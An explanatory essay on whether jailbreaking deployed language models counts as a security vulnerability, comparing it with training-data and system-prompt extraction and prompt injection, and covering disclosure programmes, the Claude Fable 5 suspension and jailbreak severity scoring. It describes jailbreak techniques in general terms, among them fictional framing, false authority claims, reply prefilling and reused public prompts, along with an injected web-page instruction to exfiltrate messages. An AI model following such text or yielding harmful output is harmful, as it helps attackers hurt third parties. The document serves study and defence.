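# Overlap between harmful-output elicitation and security vulnerabilities in deployed language models

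## How a deployed language model can be attacked

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A deployed model is one that a company has put into service, usually through a chat window or programming interface open to anyone with an account. Some attackers want help that the developer intends the model to refuse, such as writing malware or planning a weapon. Others want data that the service should not reveal, such as passages of training text, a stranger's personal details or another user's files. Both kinds of attacker often type ordinary sentences into the same text box. Researchers, standards bodies and companies disagree about whether they are doing the same thing, and the answer affects who has to fix a flaw, who should be told about it and which defences are worth paying for.

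### The parts of the system

A language model's core component is its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. During training, the model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training gives the model general skills and also stores some of the text in the weights. Nobody reads every page beforehand, so the text can include a chemistry textbook, a hacking forum and an old CV with a phone number on it.

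After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on human ratings of competing answers, partly to teach it to decline certain requests. This refusal training changes what the model tends to do but leaves much of what it has learned in place. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that attackers can target this later training to recover harmful capabilities that developers had curbed.

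The company then builds a service around the model. A system prompt, which users normally don't see, gives the model its task and instructions on how to behave. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Many services also connect the model to documents, databases or email, and some let it act through software tools, in which case people call it an agent. User accounts let the company limit how much each person can ask, keep logs and ban people. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse or leakage, including refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can act on the system.

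In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) map the boundaries in a deployed service where parties who don't trust one another meet, and find that one of them is not enforced anywhere. The developer's instructions, the user's message and the text of retrieved web pages all reach the model as tokens in a single sequence, and nothing in the sequence establishes which of them has the authority to give instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website passes a visitor's input to its database and the database runs it as a command.

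### The attacks and their names

Harmful-output elicitation means getting a model to produce content or help that its developer intends it to refuse, such as getting working ransomware from a shop's customer-service bot. A jailbreak is an input technique that gets past the model's safeguards, for instance by presenting the request as lines for a character in a story. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. A user can also elicit harmful output without a jailbreak if a gap in the refusal training leads the model to answer the request.

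Language models sometimes memorize specific training text, encoding it in their weights so that someone can recover it. Training-data extraction is querying a model so that it reproduces this text verbatim or nearly so. Some memorized text is harmless, such as software licences and famous speeches, but models sometimes also memorize personal details, such as a mobile number in an email signature. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who gave models a single sentence from a New York Times article and recovered further fragments of the article step by step. Given the right opening words, some models will complete a passage with a real email address, phone number or location. The results are inconsistent; certain models disclose email addresses at a rate above 8%, and a model may attach a real address to the wrong person. Attackers who already know a lot about the target text tend to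 recover more of it.

Membership inference aims only to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with one disease. Anyone who can confirm that a patient's record was in the training data learns that patient's diagnosis, even if the model outputs none of the record. An attacker can also use membership inference to extract training data, by having the model generate a lot of text and then testing which passages came from the training set. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites earlier work that reduces extraction to membership inference in this way.

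System-prompt extraction means getting the model to reveal its hidden instructions. For example, a passenger might persuade an airline's assistant to recite its rules for offering refunds. This is often not hard. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise developers to treat the system prompt as configuration that outsiders may well recover, and to keep secrets out of it.

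Prompt injection is an attack that makes a model treat attacker-supplied text, such as a web page or an email, as instructions. For example, an attacker might hide a line in a web page that instructs an assistant summarizing the page to send the user's private messages to a stranger. Some writers also apply the term to anything a user types to override the developer's instructions, including jailbreaks. The narrower sense is worth keeping because it distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, from attacks in which the user is often the victim.

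### Security goals and threat models

Computer security traditionally has three goals. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. Integrity means that no one alters data or systems without authorization. Availability means that the service works when its users need it. Training-data extraction violates confidentiality, and flooding a service with compute-heavy requests until it slows down for everyone violates availability.

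Harmful-output elicitation is harder to classify because it need not reveal a secret or interrupt the service for other users. Integrity is the nearest fit, if the model's refusal policy is one of the things that must stay intact. The survey by Zhou and colleagues treats it this way, listing "behavior" as one of six classes of asset, alongside user data and the weights. Of the 120 studies they coded, 44.2% concern the integrity of that behaviour, and the real share may be larger because they only sampled this part of the literature. Another survey from the same year, by Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, uses integrity for the correctness of what the system does and puts policy bypass under a separate objective, safety.

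A threat model states who the attacker is, what access they have, what they want to gain, and who is harmed. Access can range from sending prompts and reading the replies to holding a full copy of the weights. Stating all four parts matters because research fields fill them in differently, and two papers on "attacks on language models" can involve almost entirely different parties. As Zhou and colleagues observe, work on jailbreaks assumes a malicious user and an honest provider. Work on prompt injection assumes a benign user and a malicious third party, and work on stealing models treats the provider as the victim.

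### One user, two requests

A person with an ordinary account might ask a chat model, with no tools or outside data connected to it, for malware that would encrypt a company's files. The same person might then ask for a named private individual's mobile number, which the model memorized from a web page. If the model refuses both requests and the person tries to get around both refusals, the attacker and the access are the same in each case, so any difference between the two attacks must lie in the rest of the threat model.

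| | Malware | Memorized phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The developer's control over what the model will help with | A true fact about one person, encoded in the weights |
| Victim | Whoever the attacker later uses the malware against | The person whose number it is |
| What counts as success | Code that works and gives this attacker a capability gain | The correct number, recovered from training text |
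| When the harm occurs | Later, if the attacker uses the code | On disclosure, with more to follow if the attacker uses the number |
| What the refusal protects | Third parties in general, by withholding skilled work | One individual, by withholding a stored string |

In the malware column, capability gain means what an attacker can do with a model's output that they could not do with other available tools. If a web search turns up equivalent code in a minute, a successful elicitation hardly helps the attacker. Many different programs would serve the purpose, and the attacker can test one by running it. The phone number, however, has to be exactly right, and because a model can easily make up a plausible one, the attacker has to check it some other way, perhaps by calling it. The gain may also be small here if the original web page is still online, but probably not if the person whose number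 it is has had the page taken down.

The victims are more alike than one might expect. Neither has to be a customer of the service or to know that it exists.

The larger difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that refusing to give out the phone number leaves it stored in the model's weights, while malware the model refuses to write does not exist yet. An attacker who types the opening words of the old web page and lets the model continue may recover the number without triggering a refusal. Removing the number from the training data would protect the person better than any refusal. An equally clean deletion seems difficult for malware, because the skill of writing it overlaps so much with the skill of writing other software.

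### Where the standard lists put the two attacks

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks on generative AI first by the attacker's goal. Three of its categories are the traditional ones of confidentiality, integrity and availability, with privacy replacing confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth, "misuse enablement", for deliberate attempts to get around the technical restrictions an owner has placed on a system's use. The malware request therefore falls under misuse and the phone number under privacy.

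At the level of techniques, the separation between misuse and privacy attacks largely disappears. The taxonomy's index has only one entry under misuse, prompt injection, and the same entry, with the same identifier, is among the nine under privacy. The body of the document calls it "direct prompting", meaning any attack in which the system's main user is the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues add that many of the prompting techniques they describe for misuse can also be used to extract data.

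NIST defines an integrity violation as forcing a system to misperform against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. On a plain reading, that covers a jailbreak, so it is a little odd that misuse has its own heading. Vassilev and colleagues include misuse in a security taxonomy because the ways around restrictions are much the same across different models and kinds of misuse, so one can catalogue them without deciding which content a developer ought to forbid. That is a good reason to study the techniques together, but a weaker reason to think that writing malware and revealing a phone number are the same kind of failure.

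The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance for software developers, classifies risks by weaknesses in an application. The current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, released in August 2026, ranks prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second, and has no entry for misuse (OWASP, 2026). OWASP defines prompt injection broadly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarizes it as input from a legitimate user or an attacker that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Harmful content, such as the malware, therefore appears only as a possible result of prompt injection, while disclosure of sensitive information, such as the phone number, is both a possible result and a category of its own. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* reports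 that, under that category, OWASP cites a 2023 attack that extracted memorized training text from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. System-prompt extraction falls under the eighth entry, "hidden context exposure".

OWASP writes for companies that build applications, and the people eventually hit by ransomware are mostly outside that focus, so the missing entry is not a verdict on misuse. The order of the list also depends largely on judgment. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that a vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of the ranking and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents counts for the rest. Information disclosure ranks similarly on both measures, but prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. That may well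 be right, though the record would look the same if practitioners were overrating the risk.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of how adversaries attack AI systems, published by the American non-profit research organization MITRE and modelled on ATT&CK, its older catalogue for conventional hacking. ATLAS groups attackers' techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage of an operation. In this scheme, getting past a model's refusal is one step in an operation, and its purpose becomes clear only from later steps. Invicti notes that an appendix to OWASP's list maps all ten of the list's risks to ATLAS and eight other frameworks, so a security team can translate a finding from one framework's terms into another's.

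Academic classifications differ in a similar way. Wang and Luan sort attacks by direction. A jailbreak runs from data to model, because the attacker's input changes what the model does, while extraction runs from model to data. Zhou and colleagues sort adversaries by access, which puts both attacks in the same category. Their "query-only user" typically wants to extract data or elicit prohibited behaviour, among other things. Classifications therefore tend to group jailbreaks with extraction when they begin with the attacker's access, and to separate them when they begin with the attacker's goal.

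None of these schemes settles whether getting past a refusal is always a security breach or only when the attacker obtains certain things. If a refusal is a security control, anyone who gets around it has found a vulnerability, whatever they were after. If it is closer to a policy on what the model will provide, the malware is misuse and only the phone number involves a breach. Some researchers would focus on the output instead and say that in both cases the model has leaked information its developer meant to withhold.

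## The view that a jailbreak is a security vulnerability

Some researchers argue that AI developers should treat a jailbreak as a security vulnerability, whether the person using it wants malware or a stranger's phone number. Similarly, if a company's login page admitted anyone who typed a certain string, its engineers would call the page vulnerable without waiting to learn which files an intruder had opened.

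Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, make the fullest case that a jailbreak is a security vulnerability. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers before release. They point out that outside researchers keep getting around safeguards that developers put a lot of effort into. A jailbreak is also often just text, so once one person finds it, anyone can copy it. One of the two worked on research that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons. They also say that a company can usually block a jailbreak once it learns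 of it. The software industry responded to similar flaws with private reporting, severity scores and time limits for repair, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to do the same.

This argument depends heavily on the claim about repair, because reporting a flaw privately makes sense mainly if the company can do something about it before the public finds out.

Two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), took a similar but more cautious position in September 2025. Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, examines how far vulnerability disclosure methods can carry over to AI safeguards. According to Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, they apply their general term, "safeguard bypass", to ordinary jailbreaks, agent hijacking and prompt injection. The term therefore covers both a user who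 wants malware and an outsider who wants the user's files.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarizes the two bodies' advice to developers. A bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, should have a clear scope, and the developer should deal with known weaknesses before opening it. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce. The two bodies also warn that sorting through reports may take a lot of work, and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They leave open how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where a customer has deployed the model. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* adds their condition that developers first need mature security management, or they may mishandle reports.

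### Jailbreaks in the existing reporting system

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately, allowing a fixed time for repair and then publishing it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated disclosures between researchers and software vendors since 1988, and its published vulnerability notes include some for jailbreaks. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a jailbreak nicknamed Time Bandit, which exploited the model's confusion about which historical period a conversation was set in. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note 45 days later, listing the flaw as mitigated. When CERT/CC staff reproduced the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating the usage policy but still answered it.

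CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) followed in April and described one jailbreak that worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and another that worked on seven of them. The wording of each jailbreak was almost identical across services. CERT/CC considered them "of low severity on their own" and was more worried by how many services shared the weakness. Vendors changed their services in response.

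DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, told CERT/CC that the report described a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The report had included what looked like the model's internal parameters and system prompt, but DeepSeek concluded that the model had made these up, so no information had leaked. The company evidently regarded a real leak as the more serious kind of flaw. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as not affected by the first jailbreak, though the same note lists its service among those on which the jailbreak worked.

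Notes like these seem to be rare. None of the titles of 30 notes from August to October 2026 in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* mentions a jailbreak. Some of the notes concern AI software, but they describe familiar kinds of bug. In September, for example, CERT/CC warned that a Hugging Face library for running models writes remote code to disk before checking for the user's consent.

Perhaps few people think of sending jailbreaks to CERT/CC or similar bodies. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, found that AI researchers knew less about these bodies than software security experts did. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. They saw little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same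 flaw. Somebody who finds a jailbreak that works on eight services may therefore have to fill in eight forms, which takes much longer than posting it on social media.

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. Several large developers exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

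OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must first sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms require participants to get its consent before discussing any flaw, even one it has fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrowing these agreements so that researchers could tell governments and other affected developers about flaws, and could describe their work in general terms once a flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, to grade each report and notify every affected developer at once.

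Their proposal differs from ordinary software disclosure in that the agreements would still cover the full prompts and harmful outputs, apparently even after the fix. That seems sensible, because the outputs may be dangerous and the prompts may work on other developers' models. But outsiders would have less to check than they usually do with a published software flaw.

FLARE-AI, the tool that Longpre and colleagues built with help from CERT/CC and several developers, is meant to let a reporter fill in one form instead of eight and choose who should receive it. Two of its opening questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody with bad intent could use it. The answer to the second is yes for both a jailbreak that produces malware and a prompt that recovers a memorized phone number, so both would go through much the same process. This shows little more than that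 one reporting system can serve both. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any conditions that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. That definition would also cover a model that ranks job applicants by race, which hardly anyone would call a security vulnerability.

When the tool launched in July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) described it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations. It connects to CERT/CC's platform, among others. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that CERT/CC can then issue vulnerability notes and CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for software flaws.

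### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a dispute over one jailbreak took Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable AI models on the market, out of service for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released it on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers to block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to also block many requests that were probably harmless, and called this extra blocking a "safety margin".

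Britain's AISI had also been testing Fable 5. On the day of the release, its red-team lead, Xander Davies, wrote that the team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Within hours of getting access, the team had a jailbreak that got the model to give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the jailbreak could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of malicious action with software tools.

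Researchers at Amazon found a separate way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. SiliconANGLE cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, to tell him that Fable 5 had given Amazon's researchers "information that could be used in cyberattacks". According to David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch Fable 5 or withdraw it, and he declined.

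Anthropic received the export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern, so the government's reasons have to be inferred from officials' remarks and press reports. The government seems to have acted because a model with its safeguards on had given help that could be used in an attack, and because its developer would neither fix it nor take it down.

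The government's position has more merit than Anthropic acknowledged in its statement. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, only the safeguards keep ordinary subscribers from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Anyone responsible for national security might reasonably worry about a way around those safeguards, even if the first output obtained that way was harmless.

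Anthropic based its argument on what the jailbreak had actually produced. Its first statement described the technique as little more than a request for ordinary code review, and the vulnerabilities as minor, already known and within reach of other public models without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin. The company argued that no leading developer could release anything if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model.

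That comparison is a good answer to the Amazon report, although Anthropic ran it when its own product's future was at stake. It does little to address AISI's result, which concerned a different and apparently broader technique. Anthropic responded to that result by saying that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

Meanwhile Anthropic worked with the government on a fix. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day.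 Paubox quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Both sides ended up treating the jailbreak much as a software company treats a bug, with an outside report, a patch and a round of testing. They disagreed about how serious it was and had no shared way to measure severity. Amazon's finding had reached the government through a phone call between a chief executive and a cabinet member. Anthropic has since opened a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the channel requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies. They suspect that pressure from Washington explains this openness, because Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks is still closed.

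### Scoring a jailbreak

After the relaunch, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four axes:

- Capability gain over existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up real experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
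- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability gets 0.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models somebody needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they have the recipe.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the recipe. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential can get 0.

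The total score places a jailbreak in a band from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders may raise the result but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

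Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging library log4j that came to light in December 2021. According to *Log4shell*, an attacker who got the library to process a specially crafted string could make it contact an outside server and run code from there. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw in the library's code would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could have found it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output would offer no capability gain and would drop to CJS-0.

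The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry has used for about two decades. CVSS scores run from 0 to 10, and the IT firm ProperSky uses Log4Shell as an example of a 10. Log4Shell's base score did not fall when the flaw became famous.

| | CVSS | CJS |
|---|---|---|
| What gets the score | A flaw in a piece of software | A technique for getting past a model's safeguards |
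| Range | 0 to 10 | Bands 0 to 4, each several times worse than the last |
| What the score reflects | Damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and ease of exploitation | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability |
| Effect if other tools can do the same | None on the base score | Capability gain falls, possibly to zero |
| The Log4Shell case | 10 for the flaw itself | Serious in 2021 and 0 today, for a jailbreak that finds the flaw |

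A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since an attacker who already has a scanner gains nothing from the jailbreak. But Anthropic counts other AI models among the existing tools, so if a rival released a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would become less severe on the scale even though nobody had fixed anything. The moving baseline is also hard to reconcile with the login-page comparison, in which a failed control matters even if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. On the CJS scale, such a failure has no severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the scale, could correctly reply that a flaw of no severity is still a flaw, but few security teams would spend a day on one.

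The scale also suits its main author, Anthropic. By the company's account of the Amazon report, the bypass that led to the suspension gave an attacker nothing that weaker models couldn't, and would presumably have scored at or near CJS-0. This is a reason to have someone else do the grading, though it doesn't make the scale wrong. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make the same point about developers' scoring in general. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from a newsletter for security practitioners, suggests giving the job to an outside body such as OWASP, which already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

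Resilient Cyber also warns against relying too heavily on any one number. The US government recently stopped using CVSS scores to set its agencies' repair deadlines, because a severity score alone doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. CJS has a similar gap. The same jailbreak is far more worrying in a model that can change a company's live systems by itself than in a customer-service chatbot, but none of the four axes covers this difference.

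Data leaks fit the scale even worse. If someone gets past a model's safeguards and has it reproduce nearly all of a novel it has memorized, the capability gain is zero, because the novel doesn't help anyone break into a computer. Scoring stops there, and the leak ends up in the same band as a trick that does nothing. Leaking a private person's phone number would probably get the same score. Anthropic also excludes techniques for revealing Claude's system prompt from the scale, and says that it publishes those prompts anyway.

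Anthropic designed the scale for hacking, so none of this is an oversight. Extending it to leaks would take more than a fifth axis, because capability gain measures what the attacker can newly do, while the harm of a leak depends largely on what someone else has lost. Even if the novel is on sale in every bookshop and the attacker gains almost nothing, the publisher can still object to a chatbot giving it away. CVSS comes a little closer to measuring that loss, since it scores confidentiality.

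Other researchers have put both kinds of attack on one list. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform for testing AI systems that sorts its findings into 15 categories. A high-scoring case of harmful content is rated critical, as is one in which the tester extracts personal data. A general jailbreak, which could lead to either, is rated only high. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale that grades the worst action an agent actually took, regardless of the attack technique. Its example of the most severe level is an agent that sends content to an outside address and then deletes the record of sending it.

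### Whether developers can patch a jailbreak

The Fable 5 fix shows that a developer in control of its own service can block a reported technique within a few weeks. But the figure of over 99% is for that one technique and is weak evidence about the next one. Anthropic thinks that probably no model can ever be fully robust to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish how much work it takes to find a prompt that gets through, which matters more to a defender.

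This kind of repair is also less thorough than many software patches. A programmer who finds the faulty line behind a bug can often remove it, and then no rewording of the attack will bring the bug back. A new classifier only improves the detection of certain requests, and the model can still do what the jailbreak made it do.

FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the clearest case of a known jailbreak that nobody had blocked. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, first asked the model directly for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused every time. They then tried three kinds of jailbreak. The first was a prompt that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on the new model in 100% of cases and took about 15 minutes of effort. The second made a false claim about the user's authority, which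 the model tended to believe, and the third used a feature that lets customers write the beginning of the model's reply. Each succeeded 99.6% of the time, after roughly 45 and 150 minutes of work respectively. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers had substance.

Struppek and colleagues ran their tests through DeepSeek's own interface, where the company could have put a classifier in front of the model. A filter that catches one fixed, public prompt is about the easiest kind to build, so the fact that DeepSeek hadn't fixed the flaw on that service doesn't show that it was unable to. The problem is much worse for copies of the model's weights, which DeepSeek has also released. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without whatever filters DeepSeek adds later, and the company can't recall the copies.

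Safeguards on hosted models vary widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives FAR.AI's estimates of what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but did find them for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the two strongest models may be vulnerable, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Still, $14,000 is a real obstacle for many people who could easily spend 15 minutes using a prompt from social media.

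The comparison with software flaws works fairly well for a model that its developer hosts and maintains, provided that a patch means making an attack harder and more expensive. For released weights, it fails on the point that matters most to coordinated disclosure, because there is no repair to wait for. FAR.AI already handles the two cases differently. It reports a vulnerability to the developer if the developer can patch it, and tells the wider community about those that remain unpatched or that no one can patch, so that companies building on the model know about them.

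## The view that misuse and security are separate problems

Most large developers don't treat jailbreaks like software flaws, at least in their bug bounty programmes. Piao and colleagues found 11 mentions of jailbreaks in AI vendors' disclosure policies, eight of which excluded them, while all nine mentions of unauthorized access to data put it in scope.

A reasonable argument for separating misuse from security is that a jailbreak can produce harmful output without any obvious break-in. Suppose somebody with an ordinary account jailbreaks a chat model and gets it to write malware. They haven't read another customer's conversations or changed what the model tells anyone else. The company's servers are working as designed, and the next person to ask for malware will get the usual refusal.

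Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explained why Google leaves jailbreaks out of its reward programme. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so Google finds it hard to assess the harm to users. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is difficult to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw. Finally, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, in which case Google could never finish fixing them.

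Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered its AI products until October 2025, describe the difference more generally. A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, while an abuse risk often comes with a feature that the company wants to keep. Google's example is a social network that lets people upload their contacts to see which friends have joined. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use the feature to build a large database of users, so the remedy is to add a limit and keep the feature. Malware fits the description of an abuse risk quite well, because a model that can write useful software can also write malware.

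Attackers may also have little use for a jailbreak. Tim Van hamme of the security firm Blue41 (Van hamme, in *Jailbreaking*) points out that anyone who wants a model without refusals can download an open model whose refusals someone has already removed. That takes effort only once, whereas a jailbreak prompt may stop working whenever the developer improves its defences. He also thought a jailbroken chatbot revealed little that a search engine or textbook wouldn't, though he expected this to change as models improved.

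Anthropic tries to stop Claude Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and regards finding the easier ones as mostly useful to defenders. A jailbreak that got the model to find the harder ones would now be serious even if it stayed within the attacker's own session.

The argument that a jailbreak affects only the attacker's own session is weaker than it first appears, because it also applies to some leaks. Someone who gets a model to reveal a memorized phone number doesn't access anyone else's account either, and the number is also hard to patch out of the weights. If these two arguments showed that jailbreaks aren't security problems, they would show the same for much training-data extraction.

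The better argument for treating misuse and security separately is that a person whose phone number leaks can object at once, whereas malware has no identifiable victim until somebody uses it. Piao and colleagues' count of vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws of all kinds is consistent with this. Lack of demonstrable impact came up eight times and expected model behaviour seven times, while only two vendors said they couldn't patch the flaw.

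### Dividing the field by intent

Some researchers prefer to separate the problems by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty in its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. They define AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability.

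They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, and a checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets Bob detect this. Eve, who alters the message on purpose, can defeat the checksum by computing a new one. Alice and Bob need cryptography and a secret key to detect her changes, even when noise could have caused exactly the same damage.

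This distinction works less well for chatbots. Suppose a model has a gap in its refusal training and explains how to make a certain poison to anyone who asks. A novelist researching a plot and a would-be poisoner could type the same question and get the same answer, and the company couldn't tell them apart from its logs of the exchanges. Lin and colleagues list avoiding harmful instructions under safety and preventing intentional misuse under security, so the flaw belongs to both fields. Whoever receives a report of the flaw has to decide what to do about it without knowing who will ask next.

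The same problem arises with a memorized phone number. Revealing it is a safety failure if it turns up by accident in an answer about plumbers, but a security failure if an attacker deliberately extracts it. Lin and colleagues do allow for overlap, placing misuse where the two fields meet and describing how a weakness in one can lead to a failure in the other.

More importantly, Lin and colleagues' definitions don't support the companies' separation of misuse from security. They give an attacker who forces a model past its safety filters to get malicious code as a prime example of a security problem. A deliberate request for malware and a deliberate attempt to extract a phone number therefore both count as security problems. They also note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* instead counts malicious use as a safety problem.

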